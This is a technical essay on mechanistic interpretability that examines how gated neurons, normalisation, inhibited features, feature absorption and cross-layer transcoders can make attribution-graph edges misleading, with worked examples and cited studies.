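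Suppose for simplicity that the neuron's output is gate times value. If the gate is 0, a source that adds 3 to the value doesn't change the output, however well it lines up with the value direction. Suppose instead that other features supply a value of 2, and a different source raises the gate from 0 to 1 without affecting the value. This source has no edge along the value direction, yet ablating it lowers the output from 2 to 0. If the other features supplied a value of −2, ablating the same source would raise the output from −2 to 0. No fixed weight can describe the source's effect in both cases, because the sign of the effect depends on the other features.

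Real gates don't close completely. In the common SwiGLU design, the gate's inner product $g$ passes through the Swish function, $g/(1+e^{-g})$. A $g$ of 3 multiplies the value by about 2.86, but a $g$ of −1 multiplies it by about −0.27, so a slightly negative gate reverses the neuron's effect.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the gate and value directions of neurons in 12 models from families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In many neurons the two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a source can easily line up with one and miss the other. Sometimes both directions still seem to represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, because the neuron responds strongly only when both tests agree.

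They also describe neurons that change a concept only under certain conditions. In their example, the value and output directions both represent the next word "review", and the gate direction represents the expectation of a verb. When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens any existing signal for "review". If the output direction is reversed, the neuron weakens that signal. These roles are inferred from the weights alone, so they show what a neuron can do but not how often it does so.

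### Jacobians that change with the input

Gates and ordinary neurons cause the same difficulty when researchers trace autoencoder features through an MLP. The usual tool is the Jacobian, a table of slopes that shows how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. For an ungated MLP with input and output matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and nonlinear function $\phi$, the slope from a source feature to a target's pre-activation is

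$$e_t^{\top}\,W_2\,\operatorname{diag}\!\big(\phi'(W_1x)\big)\,W_1\,d_s.$$

*SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for interactions between autoencoder features, includes a derivation of this kind. The matrices and the two feature directions are fixed, but the slope of each neuron, $\phi'(W_1x)$, depends on the whole input $x$.

A source feature might excite two ReLU neurons equally, where one neuron raises the target feature by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. The slope from source to target is $+1$ on a text where only the first neuron is on, $-1$ where only the second is on, and 0 where both are on. So the same two feature directions can have a positive connection, a negative one or none, depending on which neurons are on.

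A gated neuron's slope with respect to the source has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Swish}(g)\,(w_{\text{value}}\cdot d_s) + v\,\operatorname{Swish}'(g)\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot d_s),$$

where $v$ is the inner product with the value direction. Anyone who holds the gate fixed loses the second part.

Dunefsky and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which patching on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a feature after the MLP. On other texts, the surname feature might be active without activating the later feature, or English surnames might activate the later feature just as well. One patching experiment can't rule out either possibility, and averaging over many texts would hide what happened on each one.

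Transcoders avoid the problem by replacing the neurons, which leaves a fixed virtual weight along the direct path. But the nonlinearity remains because each feature still has a threshold, and the features have to approximate gates using only one read direction each.

A single transcoder feature can't exactly reproduce a neuron that multiplies a gate by a value. Such a neuron outputs 1 when both are 1, and 0 when one is 2 and the other is 0. The feature's pre-activation at $(1,1)$ is the average of its pre-activations at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so if it is on at $(1,1)$, it must also be on for at least one of the other two inputs, where the neuron outputs 0.

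Three ReLU features can match the neuron at all three points. One computes $g+v-1$, and the other two compute $g-v-1$ and $v-g-1$, with their outputs subtracted from the first. But at $(2,0)$, where the original neuron is inactive, two of the transcoder's features are active and cancel each other. An attribution graph would show this cancellation even though it doesn't happen in the model.

Some evidence suggests that a single feature's effect through an MLP is usually close to linear. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on either side of an MLP in Pythia-410M, with a penalty that encouraged sparse connections between them. They then lowered individual source features by 1, a large change given a median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of active features, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted how much the target feature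 changed. Many of the exceptions had the shape of a JumpReLU.

However, the training pushes most of the Jacobian towards zero, so many of the pairs may agree only because the predicted and actual changes are both tiny. A linear relationship on one text also doesn't show that the slope is the same on another. Although the models and layers differ from Li's, the two results are compatible, because a few features switching on or off can account for most of the change while nearly all pairs behave linearly. Farnik and colleagues tested only ungated MLPs, though they expected their method to extend easily to gated ones.

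Another option is to trace the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons is enough to control a model's subject–verb agreement. Using neurons removes the worry that a transcoder computes differently from the layer it replaces. But the attributions still rely on gradients, so they describe the neurons' slopes on the prompt being studied.

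### Normalisation

Normalisation lets a feature affect another feature that it has no direct connection to. Suppose the stream is $(3, 4)$ and a target reads its first coordinate after the model divides the stream by its length. The length is 5, so the target's pre-activation is 0.6. A source that wrote $(0, 4)$ is perpendicular to the target's read direction, so its edge is 0. But removing the source reduces the length to 3 and raises the target's pre-activation to 1.

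More generally, if a source wrote the vector $\delta$ into a stream $x$, removing it lowers a target's pre-activation by approximately

$$\frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\left[e_t\cdot\delta \;-\; \frac{(e_t\cdot x)(x\cdot\delta)}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right].$$

The first term is the edge with the denominator fixed. Fixing the denominator removes the second term, which depends on how far the source points along the rest of the stream. In the example, the formula gives a change of −0.38, close to the true −0.40. The second term is not always negligible for small features. If a feature points partly along the rest of the stream, making it smaller shrinks both terms together, so the relative error remains.

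Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, estimated each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit in GPT-2 Small, holding the final LayerNorm denominator fixed. They compared these estimates with the effect of subtracting each head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the size of the effects.

They also removed normalisation from the GPT-2 models by replacing it with a fixed scaling, one layer at a time, while fine-tuning the models to compensate. This only slightly worsened the models' predictions on most text. The error in the direct effects necessarily fell to zero, because there was no normalisation left to freeze.

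Their experiments also included three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium that change all the logits by nearly the same amount. Changing every logit equally does not change the probabilities, so judging by their direct edges, the neurons appear to do almost nothing. But replacing their activations with their averages made the original model's predictions worse, while it had no effect in the model without normalisation. The neurons evidently work through the normalisation denominator, which lets them adjust the model's confidence without favouring any particular token.

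Removing normalisation didn't make every kind of linear estimate more accurate, though. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in activations from another prompt. When they swapped the whole residual stream at one position, the estimates were no better in the model without normalisation. Other nonlinear parts of the model apparently caused most of the error.

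### Features that other features switch off

Sometimes the most important fact about a feature is that it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues discuss how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when a user asks which sport a person plays. For Michael Batkin, the model apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him, which is reasonable because the name is invented. For Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

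The apology comes from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user excite this group, so the model declines to answer more or less by default. Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.5 from the features for conversations. On the Batkin prompt, this input turns it on. On the Jordan prompt, a known-entity feature contributes −1.2, which lowers the total to 0.3, below the threshold, and turns it off. The attribution graph for "Basketball" then has no node for the "can't answer" feature, so it omits the −1.2 edge. The graph can explain why the model chose basketball over football, but not why it answered at all.

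When Anthropic researchers tested the circuit by strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. Weakening those features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and interesting effects generally required activations far above normal. The inhibition seems real, but the circuit is probably incomplete.

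Weights that apply to all prompts don't solve the problem either. The raw virtual weight from a known-entity feature to a "can't answer" feature may be strongly negative, but so are many interference weights. Corrections based on coactivation, such as ERA and TWERA, remove real inhibitory weights along with the interference weights.

Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing pairs of prompts, such as those about Batkin and Jordan, and focusing on features that are active on at least one of the two. If such a feature is inactive on the other prompt, it plausibly could have been active there. A researcher can then add it to the graph and see which edges kept it below its threshold. This works well when the researcher already suspects what the model might otherwise have done. Without the idea that Claude declines by default, for example, there would be little reason to try an invented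 name. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore loses some of its ability to find unexpected mechanisms.

They suggest searching instead for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Li's reselection method can approximate this search with little compute, because it predicts the pre-activations of inactive features as well as active ones. On the public TopK dictionaries, 80% to 90% of the features it predicted would switch on did, and it predicted 82% to 92% of those that switched on. For measuring only a few ablations, rerunning the model is simpler, and it was also faster for typical numbers of ablations in Li's timings.

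A search like this would still miss features that several others suppress at once. If two known-entity features each contribute −0.8 to the "can't answer" feature, its pre-activation is −0.1. Removing either one raises it to 0.7, still below the threshold of 1, and only removing both switches the "can't answer" feature on. Claude's known-entity and known-answer features come in groups, so this may be common.

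Inhibition doesn't seem to be rare. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, neurons in the last layers tend to write against the value direction they read, while those in earlier layers tend to reinforce it. The attribution graphs for FLUX.1 in *DifFRACT* also contain negative edges. One FLUX.1 feature may suppress cat features when the prompt is for a dog, though this is only a hypothesis.

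Leaving out inactive features also makes graphs depend on the random starting point of dictionary training. Li trained several pairs of dictionaries on the same model from different random starts and tried to reconstruct one pair's graph from another's. Li recovered 85% of the graph, by squared size, using all of the second pair's features, but only 47% using just the active ones. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the threshold recovered about three quarters of the difference. A feature just below the threshold in one dictionary can therefore correspond to active features in another, even though the model and the text are the same.

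## Feature absorption: when the labelled feature is silent

A feature can be inactive even though the concept in its label is present and nothing in the model has suppressed the feature. For example, one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that activates on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". The model still encodes the first letter of "short", but the dictionary assigns that information to a different feature, labelled "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption, because the specific feature takes over part of what the general feature would otherwise represent. Absorption can mislead circuit researchers even when they calculate every edge correctly.

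### Why one active feature is cheaper than two

If a dictionary has separate features for "short" and for "starts with S", both must be active whenever the word "short" appears, because it always starts with S. Only the "short" feature is needed if it writes both directions, and training favours this sparser solution.

Let $p$ be a unit vector for "starts with S", and let $c$ be a perpendicular unit vector for everything else about the word "short". For simplicity, suppose that "sand" adds only $p$ to the residual stream, while "short" adds $p + c$.

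| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| General feature reads / writes | $p$ / $p$ | $p - c$ / $p$ |
| Specific feature reads / writes | $c$ / $c$ | $c$ / $p + c$ |
| Activations on "sand" (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Activations on "short" (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | $p + c$ | $p + c$ |

In the absorbed dictionary, the general feature's activation on "short" is $(p+c)\cdot(p-c) = 1 - 1 = 0$. Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbed one uses fewer active features.

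Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can also be partial. If the general feature reads $p - \delta c$ and the specific one writes $c + \delta p$, the reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, and the two activations on "short" add up to $2 - \delta$. A penalty on the sum of activations therefore always favours more absorption. The proof lets the write direction grow longer without penalty, whereas standard autoencoders fix its length. With that constraint, the sum becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty still favours absorption, but less strongly.

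The proof compares only dictionaries of this form, so it doesn't show that training will find the absorbed one. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial data built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one direction occurred only together with another, it learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

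Absorption was partial when the strength of the general direction varied a little. The general feature then had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input containing both directions, and it switched off completely when the general direction was weaker. Absorption also occurred without a perfect hierarchy. When the specific direction appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation still fell to 0.67 on inputs with both. A type of TopK autoencoder also learned to absorb. It has no explicit sparsity penalty, but its limit on the number of active features creates the same incentive.

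*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that the absorbed solution is stable because it replaces a hierarchy with two categories that never occur together, "short" and "starts with S but isn't 'short'".

*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for nearly the opposite problem, in which one shared direction for a family of concepts replaces the features for its members. If $k$ members are active and the shared direction misses a part of size $\alpha$ from each, the shared code has a lower loss once the sparsity penalty exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. For three members and $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.375. Because the result is about missing specific features, it doesn't predict how often general features will fail to activate when they should.

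### How absorption changes the edges

Suppose the two features in the table supply all of the $p$ and $c$ in the stream, and a second dictionary describes a later layer. If absorption occurs in both dictionaries, the virtual weight from the earlier "short" feature to the later "starts with S" feature is $(p+c)\cdot(p-c) = 0$, so the graph has no edge between them even though the stream carries $p$ to the later layer. A later feature that reads $p$ alone, perhaps to help the model name the letter, receives $(p+c)\cdot p = 1$, and the graph attributes all of it to "short".

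That edge is numerically correct, since ablating the "short" feature would lower the later feature by 1. The mistake comes from the labels. A researcher who wants to know whether the model uses first letters might ablate the "starts with S" feature on this word. This would change nothing, because the feature is already inactive, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the first letter doesn't matter.

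The two dictionaries needn't absorb the same pairs, which gives four possible weights from the earlier "short" feature to the later "starts with S" feature:

| Earlier dictionary | Later dictionary | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | $c\cdot p = 0$ |
| Absorbed | Absorbed | $(p+c)\cdot(p-c) = 0$ |
| Absorbed | Separate | $(p+c)\cdot p = 1$ |
| Separate | Absorbed | $c\cdot(p-c) = -1$ |

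The weight of $-1$ is probably the most misleading, because it makes "short" appear to inhibit "starts with S". The model hasn't suppressed anything, since $p$ is still in the stream at full strength, and the apparent inhibition comes only from the hole in the later feature's read direction. On the word "short", the earlier general feature contributes 1 to the later one and the "short" feature cancels it. A search for inactive features that a single ablation would activate would therefore pick out the later feature, just as it would pick out a "can't answer" feature that a famous name had suppressed.

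### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a task with known answers. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the residual stream at the word's token to predict whether the word starts with that letter. The probe's direction estimates $p$. They then found the dictionary feature whose read direction was most similar to the probe's direction.

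They tested Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, which Google DeepMind trained on the residual stream. No dictionary's features identified first letters as well as the probes did. In dictionaries with few active features per token, the best feature for a letter was rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Dictionaries with many active features had the opposite problem.

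The "starts with S" feature from layer 3 did fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) But it did not activate on "short", where a feature for variants of that word was active instead. The write direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's. Its activation was about five times as large, though, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction despite its low cosine. The worked example is much tidier, with a cosine of 0.71 between $p + c$ and $p$.

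Similarity to a probe doesn't prove that the model uses the direction, so Chanin and colleagues ablated each active feature at "short" and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they removed the probe direction from the feature's write direction and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. This is strong evidence that the model got the first letter from the small part of the feature that points along $p$.

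To measure how common this is, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all of the dictionary's main features for that letter were inactive. For each of these words, they estimated the effect of ablating each active feature. They counted a word as a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

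Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, including ones trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. The ablation method stops working in Gemma after layer 17. By then attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model answers, so ablating anything at the word itself has little effect.

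These rates are probably too low even in the earlier layers, because they leave out cases where the main feature is weakly active and cases where several specific features together absorb it.

In a related experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the main feature for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. This worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption is a plausible reason, since switching off the main feature can't remove information that a different feature carries.

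### Scores in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, adapted the measure so that it works in every layer. Instead of ablating features, they calculate how much each one contributes along the probe direction. If the main features contribute $M$ and other features contribute $A$, a word's absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

A word scores 0 if the main features account for everything the probe detects in the stream. The final score is the average over all words the probe classifies correctly. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main feature misses three words in ten and other features fully make up for it on those three, so the score is 30%. Unlike the original measure, this one also counts partial absorption.

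But the score may overstate absorption. With the settings that Karvonen and colleagues list, $A$ includes every feature with a positive contribution, however small, and excludes those with negative contributions. Suppose the main feature contributes 10, forty unrelated features contribute 0.1 each and another forty contribute −0.1 each. The unrelated features cancel out, but if the stream contains slightly more than 10 along the probe direction, the score is still $4/14$, or 29%. The scores are therefore better for comparing similar dictionaries than for estimating how many words a feature misses.

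Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption was lower in dictionaries with more active features per token. The incidental overlaps in my example can't explain this, because more active features should create more overlaps. Absorption increased with dictionary size in all seven types, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. Larger dictionaries usually describe the model's state more accurately, so anyone building circuits from their features faces a trade-off between accuracy and absorption.

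### Hierarchical dictionaries and hedging

A Matryoshka autoencoder is a set of nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the input by itself. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the general feature reads $p$, the dictionary reconstructs "short" as $p$, with a squared error of 1. If it reads $p - c$, the dictionary outputs nothing and the squared error is 2. Training therefore penalises the general feature for being silent on "short", because no other feature in the smallest dictionary can make up for it.

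Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical autoencoders beat the other autoencoders they tested by 30–40% on absorption and on one measure of how well a dictionary separates concepts. However, the hierarchical autoencoders' reconstructions were slightly worse, and their advantage often disappeared in dictionaries with more than 200 active features per token. Results for the much smaller Pythia-160M followed different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't represent concepts such as spelling well enough for the tests to be meaningful.

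Small dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging, in which a feature includes part of another feature correlated with it. Suppose one S-word in ten is "short". A dictionary with only the general feature has an average squared error of 0.10 on S-words if the feature writes $p$, but 0.09 if it writes $p + 0.1c$. The lower-error feature adds a little of "short" to the reconstruction of "sand", and it has a virtual weight of 0.1 to any later feature that reads $c$. *Feature Hedging* (2025) argues that correlated features break narrow autoencoders. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains narrow dictionaries by design, so it may reduce absorption but increase hedging.

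*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes two other ways to represent a hierarchy of features. One is an autoencoder that selects its active features one after another, which captures hierarchical structure in artificial data that ordinary autoencoders miss. The other is a method that learns the links between general and specific features along with the features themselves. A circuit researcher could at least use those links to find which specific features to check when a general one is silent.

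Chanin and colleagues were particularly hopeful about training a second autoencoder on the write directions of the first. They cite an experiment in which this method split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E", the last of which is the kind of direction that absorption hides.

### Absorption in transcoders

Most of this evidence comes from autoencoders, while attribution graphs usually use transcoders. Transcoder training also favours few active features, so it encourages absorption in the same way. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used SAEBench to compare autoencoders trained on MLP outputs with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output.

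| Model | Autoencoder scores across layers | Skip transcoder scores across layers | Layers where the transcoder absorbed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24–36% | 19–53% | 3 of 4 |
| Pythia-160M | 8–96% | 31–60% | 2 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0–83% | 5–75% | 2 of 8 |

Paulo and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders absorb features to a similar extent, and that the results are noisy. The scores vary widely between layers, and many have a reported spread of around 20 percentage points. The dictionaries also differed in quality. In Gemma, the autoencoders explained only about a fifth of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders. These results suggest that switching to transcoders doesn't solve absorption, but they can't show which kind of dictionary absorbs more.

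It is less clear how common absorption is in cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues list it as a limitation of their method and give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", but they don't report a rate.

No published study seems to have tested directly how absorption changes the edges of an attribution graph. Paulo and colleagues didn't analyse any circuits, and Chanin and colleagues measured effects on the model's answer rather than on later features. The first-letter task would be a good place to start. Researchers could train several transcoders for the same model, with different amounts of absorption, and build graphs for words on which the main feature is silent. They could then check how often the graphs leave out the first letter, and whether any negative edges into the "starts with S" features reflect real inhibition. Without such a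 test, we know from the geometry that these errors are possible, but we don't know how common they are.

### Feature splitting and the word "during"

Absorption is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a general one. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Both have accurate labels, and together they cover the same words as a general "starts with L" feature. Splitting needn't mislead anyone, although it divides what could have been one edge into several smaller ones.

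In a more troublesome case, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and features tended to be less general in larger dictionaries. The narrower features may each represent a different kind of context that calls for "during".

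They present this as an example of splitting, but the test can't rule out absorption. A general feature that misses 20% of cases at random would be active on all twelve prompts only about 7% of the time, since $0.8^{12} = 0.07$. Telling the two apart would require counting the prompts on which each feature is active. A feature active on ten or eleven of the twelve would suggest a general feature that misses some cases, while several features each active on three or four would suggest splitting.

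*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". On this view, a feature for words that start with S other than "short" is fine as long as its label mentions the exception. But researchers usually label features from the texts that activate them most, and those texts don't show where a feature is silent.

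### What supernodes repair and what they lose

Ameisen and colleagues deal with both problems by manually grouping related features into supernodes. In their graph for the acronym "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so grouping them into one supernode recombines a split feature.

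A supernode can also correct for feature absorption. If the earlier "starts with S" and "short" features form one supernode, it contributes 1 to a later reader of $p$ on both "sand" and "short". But the researcher has to notice that the "short" feature belongs in the group, and can't tell from its label that it carries information about the first letter.

The supernode also includes everything else the "short" feature writes. An edge that depends on the word's meaning therefore appears to come from "starts with S", and ablating the whole supernode on "short" removes both $p$ and $c$. If the supernode has the expected effect on a later feature, that doesn't show that the first letter caused it.

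Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand is slow and probably loses information. It also makes it harder to study how a mechanism generalises, because different members of the group may be active on different prompts. They tried to automate it by clustering features according to their write directions or edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure how coherent their groups were.

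*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping of features into supernodes and tests the supernodes by intervening on them. For comparison, it intervenes on random features from outside the groups, with the same number of features in each layer. This is a good way to check that a group's effect doesn't come only from its size and position. But it doesn't show that the group is complete, so a supernode could pass the test even if it lacks the feature that absorbed part of its concept.

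When a probe for the concept exists, splitting the edge is a more precise repair than grouping the features. Suppose a later feature reads $0.6p + 0.8c$. The edge from "short" is then 1.4, of which 0.6 comes from the first letter and 0.8 from the rest of the word. Chanin and colleagues did something similar when they removed the probe direction from the "short" feature before ablating it. But training a probe requires labelled examples, which are easy to produce for first letters but much harder for most concepts in an attribution graph.

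## Replacement models that skip a step

An attribution edge describes the replacement model, and the original model may reach the same result in a different way. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLP outputs with few active features, but not to compute them by the same steps as the original. An edge can therefore describe the replacement model exactly and correspond to nothing in the original.

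*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a single layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, $y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. Each output depends only on its own input, and a transcoder trained on random inputs learned exactly this structure. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new feature that fires on this input and writes all three outputs, and the ordinary features for those outputs stopped firing on it. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active on the repeated input instead of three.

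A made-up example shows how this changes the edges. Suppose the new feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds its activation to each of the three outputs, while the ordinary feature for the first output computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2/2 - x_3/2)$. On the repeated input, the new feature has an activation of 1 and the ordinary one has an activation of 0, so the first output is correct. But the transcoder now has a path from $x_2$ to the first output. If we set $x_2$ to zero, the transcoder's first output falls from 1 to 0.5, while the original's stays at 1.

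Olah argues that this problem is limited when every layer has its own transcoder, because each one has to match the model's state after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because one of its features can read the residual stream at layer 1 and write part of the output of layer 10, bypassing everything the model computes in between.

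### A two-step circuit reduced to one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible inputs. The first layer has four neurons:

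$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are both 1 and $i$ is 1. If only one XOR is true, $e+f+g+h$ is 1 and $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values $a$ through $i$ has its own dimension in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with each other.

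Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of these each detect one of the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four correct the intermediate values when one of the XORs is false.

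One feature can recognise a whole input. The sum $a - b + c - d$ is 4 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and at most 2 for the other 15 inputs. A feature that applies a threshold of 3 to this sum therefore fires only on that input. Four such features form a lookup table for $i$.

The original network instead computes its answer entirely from the intermediate values $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$. If we stop them from reaching the second layer, $i$ is $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ on every input, so the network gets all four true cases wrong. The lookup table would still get them right, because it reads only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. A graph built from the cross-layer transcoder would show no path from the intermediate values to the answer. When Lange and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second-layer features read only the intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

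Some readers of an early version of this work doubted that the difference matters if both circuits always give the same answer. One of them cared about unfaithful circuits only when they make wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The lookup table fails that test. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, $e = 2$ and the original gives $i = 1$. But none of the four lookup features receives more than 3, so none activates and the table gives 0. This is a calculation for the idealised table, not a test of the trained dictionary. Lange replied that faithfulness is a stricter requirement than agreement on new inputs, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods. That seems right, but in practice the harm would come from disagreement on new inputs.

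### Why extra write directions are nearly free

The sparsity penalty favours the lookup table. For each feature, Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty proportional to

$$\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec}\rVert\,a\big),$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation, $c$ is a constant, and $W_{dec}$ is all of the feature's write directions joined into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. A feature that writes to four layers therefore has a norm of 2, while four separate features would have norms adding up to 4.

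The tanh function makes the discount larger because it flattens near 1. If $c\,\lVert W_{dec}\rVert\,a$ is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is 0.964. Writing equally strongly to a second layer raises the penalty to 0.993, an increase of only 0.03, whereas activating a similar new feature in the second layer would add another 0.964. In a TopK dictionary, where only the number of active features matters, writing to extra layers adds no penalty.

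The penalty applies only to active features, so the size of the lookup table does not by itself rule out this shortcut in larger circuits. An expression that joins ten XORs would need 1,024 lookup features, compared with 21 neurons in the original. When the expression is true, however, the table has only one active feature, while the original has eleven active neurons. The size of the dictionary still sets a limit, and Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible for many real computations.

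They propose adding up the lengths of a feature's write directions separately, so that writing to $N$ layers counts as $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. One reader had already tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The change also produced a wider range of norms, which made the penalty harder to tune. The reader reported this informally and didn't measure faithfulness. The tanh may partly explain the small effect. In the example above, the new rule raises the penalty for a feature with two write directions from 0.993 to 0.999, which is still far less than the penalty for two separate features.

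### Early layers in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody knows their true circuits. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, using the same 100 million tokens and 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders were also trained jointly, but they had similar numbers of active features in every layer, so the imbalance doesn't simply reflect how hard each layer is to describe.

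The imbalance takes a different form in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They fixed the total number of active features and let training distribute them among the layers. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct and received the most active features, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8, although it was much easier to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. A JumpReLU version also peaked in layer 16. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the extra features in early layers to how easily they can write to later ones.

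Neither result shows that a dictionary skipped a step, because a cross-layer transcoder that correctly merged repeated features would also have fewer active features in its later layers.

Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from a public cross-layer transcoder with graphs from Google DeepMind's per-layer transcoders. They added up the positive edges from each layer's features. All layers contributed about equally with the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1 with the cross-layer transcoder. They give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another, and don't explain the difference.

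Part of this contrast comes from how edges are counted. An edge from a cross-layer feature counts everything the feature writes to later layers towards the layer where it reads. A feature that reads at layer 1 but mostly writes at layer 20 would therefore appear as an early contribution. The two dictionaries also came from different groups, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

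### The MIT licence

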